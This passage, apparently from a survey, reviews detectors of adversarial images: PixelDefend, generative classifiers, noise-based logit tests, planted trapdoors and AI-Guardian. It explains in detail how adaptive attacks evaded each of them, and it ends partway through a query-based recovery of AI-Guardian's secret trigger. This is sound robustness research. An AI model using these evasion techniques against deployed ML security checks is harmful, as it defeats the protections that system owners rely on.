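Each attack targeted a random wrong label. A distance of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner had to reimplement the CIFAR-10 version because the published code covered only MNIST. The comparison with cryptography fails because autoencoders trained on the same images for the same task behave alike, whereas two random keys have nothing in common.

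Even an attacker who did not know about MagNet could do better by using a different attack. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes MagNet as less effective against EAD than against the C&W attack.

A reformer can also make a perturbation larger. Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, which repairs images with a different kind of generative network, and found that the repaired images were about 35% further from the originals than the adversarial images were. The repair also made faint lines in the adversarial digits more pronounced. The network had been trained to correct only fast gradient sign examples.

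### PixelDefend's likelihood test

An autoencoder gives only an indirect measure of how natural an image is. PixelCNN, a generative model for images, assigns each image a probability. It predicts every colour value from the ones before it, working along each row from the top of the image, and multiplies the results:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a model predicts a three-pixel image one value at a time and assigns the actual values probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the image's probability p(x) is their product, 0.01. Real images have thousands of values and extremely small probabilities, so researchers report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values, in bits per dimension. A lower figure means the image is more probable under the model.

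Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, turned this into a detector by ranking an input against the N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images no more probable than x) / (N + 1)

An input that is at least as probable as only 499 of the 50,000 training images has a p-value of 1%. The p-values of ordinary test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a cutoff of 5% should reject about 5% of them.

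On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, every attack that Song and colleagues tried lowered the probability that PixelCNN assigned to the images, although its training used neither the attacks nor the classifier. The test worked best against attacks that made larger changes, such as the fast gradient sign method, and less well against DeepFool and C&W. It also flagged images with random noise of the same size, although this noise only reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87%. The test therefore detects unusual fine detail, whether or not that detail misleads the classifier. This makes it sensitive to many attacks, but it could also cause false alarms on images from a noisy camera.

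PixelDefend also purifies the image before classification, adjusting each pixel value by up to 16 steps to make the whole image more probable under the generative model. Song and colleagues reported that this, combined with adversarial training, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%.

### Making an adversarial image more probable

Song and colleagues noticed that PixelCNN makes it easy to detect perturbations that lower an image's probability, but not ones that raise it. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that changes the label and keeps the probability high. They expected such perturbations to be hard to find, partly because the classifier and PixelCNN have separate parameters and gradient descent had failed to raise PixelCNN's probabilities in their own experiments.

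*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports a joint attack on the classifier and the PixelCNN detector. In its reproduction of the original result, the detector used a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension, caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples and rejected 1% of natural images. The joint attack added λ times the negative log-likelihood to the classifier's loss and ran PGD on the sum, with the same budget of 8/255. The detector caught none of the new examples, and PixelCNN assigned them higher likelihood than the unaltered photographs.

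The earlier trouble with gradients arose at least partly because Song and colleagues' PixelCNN treated the 256 possible values of each colour as separate categories. The paper found that gradient descent could raise the likelihood once the model used a smooth distribution over values.

An attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs cut the purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports 9% with BPDA. Adding the purifier to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

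### Why a probable image need not be natural

The likelihood test may have failed only because PixelCNN was a poor model of natural images, but Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly perfect model can give no general guarantee. They studied class-conditional models, which estimate a separate density p(x | y) for each class and assign an input to the class that makes it most probable.

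Their proof uses two artificial classes in a space with d dimensions:

- Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, with a small share λ₁ inside the ball of radius 1.
- Class 1 lies almost entirely between radius 2 and radius 3, with a much smaller share λ₂ inside the ball.

The model matches class 1 exactly. For class 0, its only error is that it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ. This error is tiny in high dimensions because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

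With d = 1,000, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁹, the inner ball holds only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴¹, of the larger ball's volume. The model therefore gives class 0 a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹ of falling in the inner ball, and class 1 a probability of 10⁻⁹. As a result, it labels every point there as class 1 with great confidence, although class 0 is actually a thousand times more common there.

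An attacker can move any point in the shell, which contains almost half of the data, inwards by at most 0.1. This changes the label from 0 to 1 and vastly increases the model's density at the point, so no test for low likelihood can catch the change. The model can still be arbitrarily close to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The example rules out a general guarantee, but photographs may not have this structure. Fetaya and colleagues therefore trained class-conditional models on real images too, and blended pairs of images from different classes. The blends were far less probable than real digits on MNIST, as hoped, but more probable than real photographs on CIFAR-10.

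One reason is that the label contributes very little to an image's likelihood. For a ten-class model to assign 99.999% probability to a label, the image must be about a million times more probable under that class than under each of the others. A factor of a million is only 20 bits, whereas a whole CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 10,000. An image therefore has almost the same log-likelihood with the wrong label as with the right one, so training for likelihood does little to make the model distinguish them.

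A natural-looking image from the generative model can also fool a classifier. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. In *Obfuscated Gradients*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner searched the generator's outputs and found digits that were close to real ones but misclassified. A perfect version of the defense would leave these digits unchanged. The actual defense finds the nearest image only approximately, which changed the adversarial digits. An attack on the complete system succeeded 45% of the time.

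### Two attacks on the same likelihood detector

Fetaya and colleagues also attacked their models, each of which served as both classifier and detector. They used the C&W attack and the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, then moves it towards the original while keeping the labels different. To fool the classifier and detector together, they treated rejection as an extra class and started from a real image of the target class that the detector accepted.

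The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier without being detected, with ranges for two versions of the model. The L₂ budget was 1.5 on MNIST and about 0.13 on CIFAR-10, which is less than one step per colour value.

| Dataset | Attack | Ignoring the detector | Targeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0% | 3–6% |
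| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector stopped at least 94% of joint C&W attacks but no boundary attacks, so testing with only the C&W attack would have overstated its robustness. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that the boundary attack works on CIFAR-10 because its path between two photographs passes through images to which the model assigns high likelihood. On MNIST, the path crosses a region that the model correctly rejects.

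They describe their MNIST models as robust, but the results in the table cast doubt on this. The boundary attack that ignored the detector fooled both the classifier and the detector on at least 36% of digits, so undetected adversarial examples existed within the budget. The version that targeted both found none of them, so its search failed.

### A generative classifier that can reject

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed a more elaborate generative classifier in 2019, which Tramèr and colleagues included among the thirteen defenses that they bypassed. For each class k, an encoder network takes the image and the label k and gives a distribution over short codes. The classifier draws ten codes η from it. One decoder turns each code back into an image x*, and another turns it into a predicted label y*. The score for a code is

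−‖x − x*‖² − CE(y*, k) + log p(η) − log q(η | x, k)

The four terms measure different things:

- The squared distance between x and x* is the reconstruction error.
- The cross-entropy CE(y*, k) is small when the label decoder agrees with k.
- p(η) is how common the code is over all inputs.
- q(η | x, k) is how strongly the encoder favours the code for this image and label.

To compute the class's logit, the system raises e to each of the ten scores, averages the results, and takes the logarithm. A detector then compares the class probabilities with the average for training images of the same class and rejects the input if they differ too much. For CIFAR-10, the system models the activations of VGG, an ordinary classifier, instead of the pixels.

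In the original tests, attacks on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy to zero. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image a uniform grey.

Tramèr and colleagues first added random perturbations to MNIST digits, and a few thousand attempts per image cut accuracy below 50%. This worked because the system's random codes made it mislabel even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image until the system mislabelled it. At a 5% error rate, 14 attempts give an even chance of a wrong label. Drawing more codes would fix this but slow every classification.

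They then looked for examples that would work reliably. Of the four terms, only the cross-entropy differed much between classes. The reconstruction error, which was meant to show that an image did not fit its label, hardly affected the choice of class. A PGD attack on the cross-entropy alone, averaged over 100 codes, cut accuracy below 5% on both datasets, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack did not target the detector, which still caught only 20% of these examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

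The detector's divergence was slow to compute, and adding it to the attack did not work. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the image's VGG activations to those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

On MNIST, each adversarial example worked about 90% of the time. The remaining failures probably came from the system's randomness, since it also mislabelled up to a tenth of clean images. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which did not change the system's accuracy, their attack reached a 100% success rate. It increased the cross-entropy and stopped as soon as the detector accepted a mislabelled image.

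### Capsule networks and diffusion models

An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs its input without using the classifier's label. In 2019, Qin and colleagues proposed making the reconstruction depend on the label. They used capsule networks, which represent each class by a group of activations called a capsule, and reconstructed the image from the predicted class's capsule alone. If the network labels an altered image of a truck "cat", the reconstruction should look more like a cat, so the reconstruction error should be large.

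To evade this detector, an attacker has to find an image that fits the wrong class well enough to be reconstructed from that class's capsule. Qin and colleagues designed a joint attack that lowers the reconstruction error while changing the label. It produced undetected adversarial examples, but succeeded less often than an attack on the classifier alone, and its success depended heavily on how similar the original and target classes looked. This is encouraging, since an attack that has to make a truck look something like a cat changes the image visibly. But this conclusion depends on the joint attack having been strong and on reconstructions good enough to tell classes apart, which are harder to produce for photographs than for digits.

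Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, offer another measure of how natural an input is. At each noise level t, the model estimates the gradient of the log-density, which is the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable fastest. Zhang and colleagues built a detector on this in 2023. Their expected perturbation score averages the gradient over many noise levels:

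EPS(x) = E over t [ ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) ]

where xₜ is the input with noise of level t added. The detector compares the result with those of ordinary images, using the maximum mean discrepancy. Averaging gives a steadier signal than one gradient would, because each noise level shows the model a different version of the image.

The averaging also slows an adaptive attack, since every step requires many passes through a large network. But the whole calculation is differentiable, and an attacker can handle the noise with expectation over transformation. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that slowing an attack down does not make a defense more robust, and PixelDefend is an example. Song and colleagues spent about ten hours generating 100 attack images, none of which fooled their purifier. Within months, two other groups had cut its accuracy to 10% or less.

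## How predictions respond to random noise

Random noise can also help detect adversarial examples without a generative model. Adding a little noise to an ordinary photograph usually barely changes a classifier's prediction. An attack tailors its changes to one image, so noise may partly undo them. Dropout uncertainty uses a similar idea but puts the randomness inside the network. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added noise to the image and measured how the logits changed.

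### The average shift

Suppose the classifier labels an image x as class y. For every other class i, the detector measures how much noise δ changes the difference between the two logits, averaged over many random draws:

shiftᵢ(x) = E[ (Zᵢ(x + δ) − Z_y(x + δ)) − (Zᵢ(x) − Z_y(x)) ]

A positive shift means that noise moves the prediction from y towards i. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues standardise each shift by its mean and standard deviation on the training images. The detector rejects the image if any standardised shift exceeds the threshold for that pair.

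The example below uses invented numbers and skips the standardisation. An attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it a truck.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without noise | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Average logit with noise | 6.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Difference from truck without noise | −3.0 | −8.0 | – |
| Difference from truck with noise | −1.2 | −6.7 | – |
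| Shift | 1.8 | 1.3 | – |
| Threshold | 1.0 | 1.5 | – |

The shift towards cat exceeds its threshold, so the detector rejects the image. Truck still has the highest logit after the noise, so checking whether the label changes would have missed the attack. The shift also suggests that the original label was cat, and Roth and colleagues used such shifts to correct many of the labels.

They found that adversarial images on CIFAR-10 were about 13 times closer to their originals than to the nearest other image in the dataset. Noise should therefore tend to move the prediction back towards the original class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples made with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and wrongly rejected 0.2% of ordinary images. It caught 91.6% of examples from the L₂ C&W attack on a smaller network, with 4.8% false positives.

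Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which averaged the usual PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of the adversarial examples, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. They compared this favourably with the result for dropout uncertainty. But they had borrowed the averaging from Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, and it was less suited to a detector that measures shifts in logits.

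### Sensitivity to noise and confidence

Tramèr and colleagues showed why the adaptive attack had failed by rearranging the shift into two parts:

shiftᵢ(x) = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = E[ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Z_y(x + δ) ]

s₂ = Z_y(x) − Zᵢ(x)

Here s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, which measures the classifier's confidence. The predicted class's average lead with noise is −s₁, so s₁ is large and positive when noise tends to change the label to i. In the cat example, s₁ is −1.2 and s₂ is 3.0, and their sum is the shift of 1.8.

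The next table shows truck's lead over cat for four images that the classifier labels as trucks. The numbers are again invented, and the threshold is 1.0.

| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat altered by C&W, low confidence | 0.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| Cat altered by PGD | 20.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Cat altered by PGD, averaged over noise | 25.0 | 21.0 | 4.0 |

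The low-confidence C&W example lies just across the boundary between cat and truck. Its s₂ is close to zero, but noise easily pushes it back across the boundary, which makes s₁ large. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's confidence, which makes s₂ abnormally large. Even if noise doesn't change the label, it can reduce a lead of 20 by far more than it would reduce a lead of 7.

Running PGD on a loss averaged over random noise (expectation over transformation) makes the wrong label more stable and lowers s₁. But the loss still rewards higher confidence, so s₂ stays abnormally large. To avoid detection, an adversarial image must be about as stable under noise as an ordinary image and classified with no more confidence.

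### Copying the logits of an ordinary image

Tramèr and colleagues met the condition on confidence by copying the logits of an ordinary image g from another class. They used PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(g)‖²

with an L∞ budget of 8/255. If g is a truck and the match is exact, x′ has the same label and the same s₂ as g. On CIFAR-10, the attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught only 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it combined ten. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the thresholds, which have to change as the defender adds sources if the false positive rate is to stay the same.

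This attack does not control s₁, because an image can have ordinary logits and still be unusually sensitive to noise. An extended version of the attack therefore also matched the logits of noisy copies of x′ to Z(g), averaging over the noise. The detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples. If the logits match Z(g) both with and without noise, s₁ and s₂ cancel and every shift is zero. Ordinary images tend to have slightly positive shifts, which may be why the detector rejected some of them but no adversarial ones.

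Logit matching may work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, because earlier research had found it hard to make such a classifier give one image the logits of another. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with such a classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) pointed out that nobody had tested the detector against attackers who could only submit images and observe the results.

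### Retraining a detector on logit matching

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, developed a very similar attack independently. Instead of copying one image, they matched the average logits of all images that the classifier assigns to the target class t. They computed one average without noise, h_t, and another with noise, h′_t, and minimised

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75 · E‖Z(x′ + δ) − h′_t‖

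They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes an image's ten logits and the average of each logit under noise. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each detector caught on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the first column gives the standard deviation of the noise before clipping to that range.

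| Noise | Detector | C&W loss | C&W loss, averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Original test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| | Neural network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | Original test | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| | Neural network | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Original test | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| | Neural network | 99.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

The results at a noise level of 10 support the explanation based on confidence. Noise that strong pushes most pixel values to one extreme or the other and leaves almost no trace of the image. The logits for the noisy images should then all be similar, so the test mostly measures the model's confidence on the image without noise. It still caught 88.2% of the examples from the noise-averaged attack, which aimed for very high confidence (κ = 50).

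Hosseini and colleagues then trained the neural network on logit-matching examples, using noise of 0.1. It detected 62.7% of new logit-matching examples at a 5% false positive rate, possibly because the attack aims every example at the same class average, while ordinary images vary around it. But when they added the detector's loss to the attack, detection fell to 1.7%.

Next, they attacked and retrained the detector 25 times, each time using 1,000 new adversarial examples and 1,000 ordinary images. The final detector caught 83.1% of examples from the original logit-matching attack, but only 2.9% of those from a new attack against it, which is below its 5% false positive rate. Retraining had therefore improved detection of earlier attacks without making new ones harder.

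Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. They tested only one classifier, without adversarial training, and one small detector, so their experiment does not show this for every system. Feature matching gives a more general reason to expect failure, because an attacker has to match only the 20 numbers per image that this kind of detector takes as input.

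### Requiring an image to be easy to attack

An attacker can make an image stable under noise by moving it far into the region of the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to prevent this by adding a second condition. Their detector accepts an image only if:

- its class probabilities change little when the detector adds Gaussian noise, and
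- a gradient attack on the image can change its label within a few steps.

The second condition uses a classifier's vulnerability to attack as evidence that an image is genuine, because ordinary images usually lie close enough to a class boundary for an attack to change their labels quickly. An adversarial image that has only just crossed a boundary should fail the noise test. If it has moved far enough to pass, changing its label again should take too many steps. Yu and colleagues called the two conditions mutually exclusive for an attacker.

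The detector separately counts the steps needed to reach a chosen class and the steps needed to reach any other class. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.03, it caught 97.6% of PGD examples made without knowledge of the detector, with a 5% false positive rate. Checking an ordinary image took about five seconds, mostly because of the step counts.

Yu and colleagues also designed a joint attack that minimised

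λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label. To avoid excessive confidence, it pushes the classifier's output toward the original image's probabilities, with those of the correct and target classes swapped. L₂ is low when noise hardly changes the prediction. L₃ and L₄ are low when one gradient step can change the label, which should help the image pass the two tests that count steps.

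The table shows detection rates on ImageNet for the version of this attack that uses the usual PGD loss. Every column uses a 20% false positive rate, and the L∞ budget is 0.1, which often produces visible changes. The learning rate controls how far the attack moves at each step.

| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
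| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Feature squeezing caught less than 1% of examples when attacked in a similar way. Yu and colleagues took the opposite trends in the two middle columns as evidence that attackers face an unavoidable trade-off. But a poorly balanced search would produce the same pattern. The attack gave L₂, L₃ and L₄ equal weight, and changing the learning rate determined which test it evaded.

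### How an image can meet both conditions

In high dimensions, an input can be close to a decision boundary and still keep its label under random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must typically have a length of about √d times the distance to the boundary to change the label, where d is the number of pixel values. This is because almost all of a random change runs parallel to the boundary, while an attack can move straight towards it.

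For example, a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at an L₂ distance of 0.5. An attack that can spread its change evenly can cross the boundary by changing each value by about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a length of about 39, but its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The noise would have to move five standard deviations in that direction to cross, and the chance of that is about one in 3.5 million.

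The calculation is the same on either side of the boundary, so a misclassified image can be as stable under noise, and as easy to push across the boundary, as an ordinary one. To achieve this, the attacker needs to stop at a suitable distance inside the wrong class.

Tramèr and colleagues searched for that distance directly, without the four-part loss. They first ran 100 steps of PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image x′, and then blended it with the original:

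x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

Every blend stays within the perturbation budget because both x and x′ do. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes missed a suitable blend between two of those values, so the attack used a binary search instead. If a blend passed the noise test but took too many steps to change label, the search moved towards the original. If it changed label quickly but failed the noise test, the search moved towards x′. If it failed both tests, the search started again from a new adversarial image.

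With the original budgets, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

They also found a weakness in how the detector counted steps. The size of each step in its gradient attack was proportional to the gradient, whereas standard L∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign. With the usual loss, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when it is unsure. The number of steps therefore depended heavily on confidence and was a poor measure of distance from the decision boundary.

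Tramèr and colleagues thought that using the sign would probably have made the detector more effective, but did not test this. This change would not remove the underlying problem, because an attacker could still look for a blend at a distance typical of ordinary images.

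## Trapdoors planted in the classifier

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed training the classifier so that attacks leave a trace the defender already knows, whereas the detectors described so far look for traces that attacks happen to leave. The defender adds weaknesses, called trapdoors or honeypots, which should be easier for an attack to find than the classifier's natural ones. The detector then rejects inputs whose activations resemble those a trapdoor produces.

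The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model gives a chosen label to any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored traffic sign classifier might label any sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit. With trapdoors, the defender plants the triggers and expects attackers' searches for adversarial examples to lead to them.

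### Planting a pattern for each label

The trapdoor for a label t is a faint pattern, Δₜ, made of random values in five small squares scattered across the image. The defender adds it by moving each pixel in those squares a tenth of the way towards the pattern's value:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × pattern value

A pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.28 where the pattern's value is 1. Writing x + Δₜ for the image with the pattern blended in, the defender trains the classifier to minimise

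loss(f(x), y) + λ · Σ loss(f(x + Δₜ), t), summed over every label t except the correct label y

The first term keeps ordinary images correctly labelled. The second teaches the classifier to return t whenever the pattern for t is present.

After training, the defender adds Δₜ to many images from other classes and averages their activations in the layer before the softmax. This average is the trapdoor's signature, Sₜ. When an input arrives, the classifier labels it, and the detector compares its activations h(x) with the signature for that label by cosine similarity:

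cos(h(x), Sₜ) = h(x)·Sₜ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖Sₜ‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists of activations are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the signature is (1, 3, 0). An adversarial image with activations (1.2, 2.8, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.99, while an ordinary image of the same class with activations (3, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.57. A threshold of 0.8 would separate them. In practice, the defender uses ordinary images to set each label's threshold for a chosen false positive rate.

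### Results against attacks that ignored the trapdoors

The table shows the share of targeted adversarial examples that the detector caught at a 5% false positive rate when every label had a trapdoor. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and YouTube Face contains the faces of 1,283 people. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient by taking small random steps.

| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face |
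|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 96.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| EAD | 98.6% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| BPDA | 100% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 94.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 94.8% |

BPDA only helps against steps with no useful gradient. A trapdoored classifier has no such steps, so although Shan and colleagues call BPDA the strongest known attack, their BPDA test is essentially a second PGD test.

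The trapdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.04%. Shan and colleagues also tested the detector on high-confidence examples, which had defeated LID. When they raised the C&W confidence parameter κ to 50, LID caught fewer than 2% of the examples, while the trapdoor detector caught at least 97% at every κ from 0 to 100. They suggest that an attack that seeks high confidence is more likely to follow a strong shortcut.

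They also repeated the comparison on a traffic sign classifier without a trapdoor. Adversarial and ordinary images had similar scores there, which is good evidence that the trapdoor had changed where the attacks ended up.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) supports this for classifiers backdoored by an attacker rather than a defender. It finds that adversarial examples for these classifiers have features similar to those of images containing the trigger.

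### What the proof covers

Shan and colleagues also offer a proof about trapdoors that change the label to t for at least 97% of inputs. If an altered image has almost the same activations as an image containing such a trapdoor, then by their theorem the alteration will also produce t at least 97% of the time.

The detector depends on the converse, that any alteration which produces t must have activations like the trapdoor's. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this, and that attackers may not always follow the trapdoors. The training loss also has no term that removes the classifier's natural adversarial examples. The evidence that attackers will use the trapdoors is therefore experimental, and all the results above come from attackers who were not trying to avoid them.

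### Attempts to remove the trapdoors

Shan and colleagues first considered attackers who try to remove the trapdoors, make adversarial examples on the cleaned classifier and send them to the real one. Pruning little-used neurons lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 32%, and under 5% of the resulting attacks worked. Neural Cleanse, a tool for finding backdoors, looks for a few labels that behave differently from the rest, so it found nothing when every label had a trapdoor. Training a substitute model on the classifier's outputs copied the trapdoors too, and the detector caught over 95% of the examples made on the substitute.

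They then gave the attacker the exact patterns, which made it possible to train the trapdoors away. On GTSRB, the detector caught only 7.4% of the examples made on the cleaned classifier. But these examples rarely worked on the trapdoored classifier, which gave at most 6.7% of them their target label across the datasets and attacks. For examples made on the original classifier, before the trapdoors were added, the figure was at most 3%.

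Shan and colleagues concluded that planting trapdoors changes a classifier so much that adversarial examples no longer transfer to it. But targeted examples often lose their target label even when they transfer between ordinary classifiers. Measuring transfer between two classifiers without trapdoors would show how much of the failure the trapdoors caused. An attacker who has the trapdoored classifier's weights doesn't need transfer and can attack it directly while avoiding the trapdoor signature.

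### Carlini's partial break

Carlini took this approach in 2020, after Shan and colleagues gave him early access to their code. His first attack used the usual weighted sum, with cosine similarity to the signature as the detector's score and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Shan and colleagues had already tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him. It lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46, while earlier attacks had not brought it below 0.97. His second attack, an early version of orthogonal gradient descent, lowered the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the examples at a 10% false positive rate. The work took him two and a half hours from when he first opened the code.

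The attacker does not need to know the signature. If ordinary attacks really do end up at the trapdoor, then averaging the activations of many ordinary adversarial examples gives a good estimate of it:

estimated signature = E[h(A(x))]

where A(x) is the result of an attack that ignores the detector. Carlini ran the same attack with this estimate in place of the true signature, and it again broke the defense. Keeping the signature secret is therefore of little use. A trapdoor that attracts nearly every attack gives its signature away, while one that attracts few attacks catches few of them.

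Carlini also argued more generally that if an attacker can find two adversarial versions of an image whose activations are at right angles, and submits one at random, the detector can catch the attack at most half the time. This is true for a single signature if the threshold is above about 0.71, because no signature can have a higher similarity than that to both sets of activations. With a lower threshold or several signatures, the detector could catch both versions.

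The break covered only the basic defense. Shan and colleagues changed the defense in response, and Carlini left the new version for others to test.

### Several trapdoors and random neurons

The first change was to plant several trapdoors for each label to try to cover more of the feature space. The second was to compare only a random subset of neurons, which the defender can replace at any time with almost no extra work. A subset works because the trapdoor affects activations throughout the classifier. On GTSRB, comparing about 900 neurons drawn at random from any layers after the first two caught more than 96% of examples from attacks that ignored the detector.

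The final version of Shan and colleagues' paper includes MNIST tests of two attacks by Carlini, each using up to 10,000 steps. In both, the attacker knew how many trapdoors there were. In the first, the attacker also knew the trapdoors themselves and succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defense. The success rate fell to 40% when the defender used only 5% of the neurons for each comparison, but planting more trapdoors hardly reduced it. The second attack estimated the signatures from ordinary adversarial examples and succeeded less than 40% of the time when the defender combined both changes.

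Shan and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and accept that both attacks effectively break the basic defense. A success rate near 40% is still high for a defense, and MNIST is the easiest of their four datasets to defend. An attacker can also account for the random choice of neurons by averaging the similarity over many subsets, as attackers do with other kinds of randomness.

### Orthogonal descent on CIFAR-10

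A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the defense on CIFAR-10 using models that Shan and colleagues had trained. They describe the defense as leaving out a random sample of neurons, so their result seems to apply to at least part of the amended version. As a baseline, they ran the fast gradient sign method, which isn't designed to evade the detector. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector recognised the examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994.

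Their own attacks, selective and orthogonal descent, also targeted the detector. The table gives the success rates at false positive rates of 5% and 50%. The originally reported success rate was 2%.

| Attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |

The paper's text reports an attack success rate above 99.9% even at a 50% false positive rate, but its table gives 93% at the smaller budget. Either figure means the defense failed, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

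At a 50% false positive rate, the threshold is the median similarity between ordinary images and the trapdoor. At least 93% of the adversarial images were therefore less like the trapdoor than the median ordinary image. A defender could also reject images that are unusually unlike the trapdoor, but an attacker could respond by stopping the search once the similarity reached a normal value.

### AI-Guardian and its secret trigger

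In *AI-Guardian*, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) use a planted backdoor to correct adversarial examples instead of rejecting them. They noticed that when an adversarial image also contains a backdoor trigger, the trigger usually determines the label, so they add a secret trigger to every input.

The secret has three parts: a mask M that marks which pixels to keep, a pattern Z that replaces the others, and a permutation P that shuffles the class labels. The trigger turns an image x into

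t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z

The defender trains the classifier f to give the correct label y for an input x and the shuffled label P(y) for t(x), which is x with a trigger added. To classify an input, the system adds the trigger, runs f and reverses the shuffle, returning P⁻¹(f(t(x))). Suppose P turns 3 into 8. An ordinary 3 with the trigger gets the label 8, which the system converts back to 3. If an attacker has altered the 3 so that f would label it 5 without the trigger, adding the trigger should still produce an 8, and the system should still return 3.

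Zhu and colleagues reported that this cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, with a 0.9% loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They acknowledged that the trigger must stay secret and that the method has no theoretical guarantee. The attacker in their tests could access f's weights but not M, Z or P, which stayed on the defender's server.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three parts without access to the server. He assumed, as the original paper had, that the attacker could submit images to the protected system and see its logits.

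1. **The mask.** He submitted a blank image, then changed one pixel at a time. If the logits stayed exactly the same, the system was replacing that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this took 785 queries.
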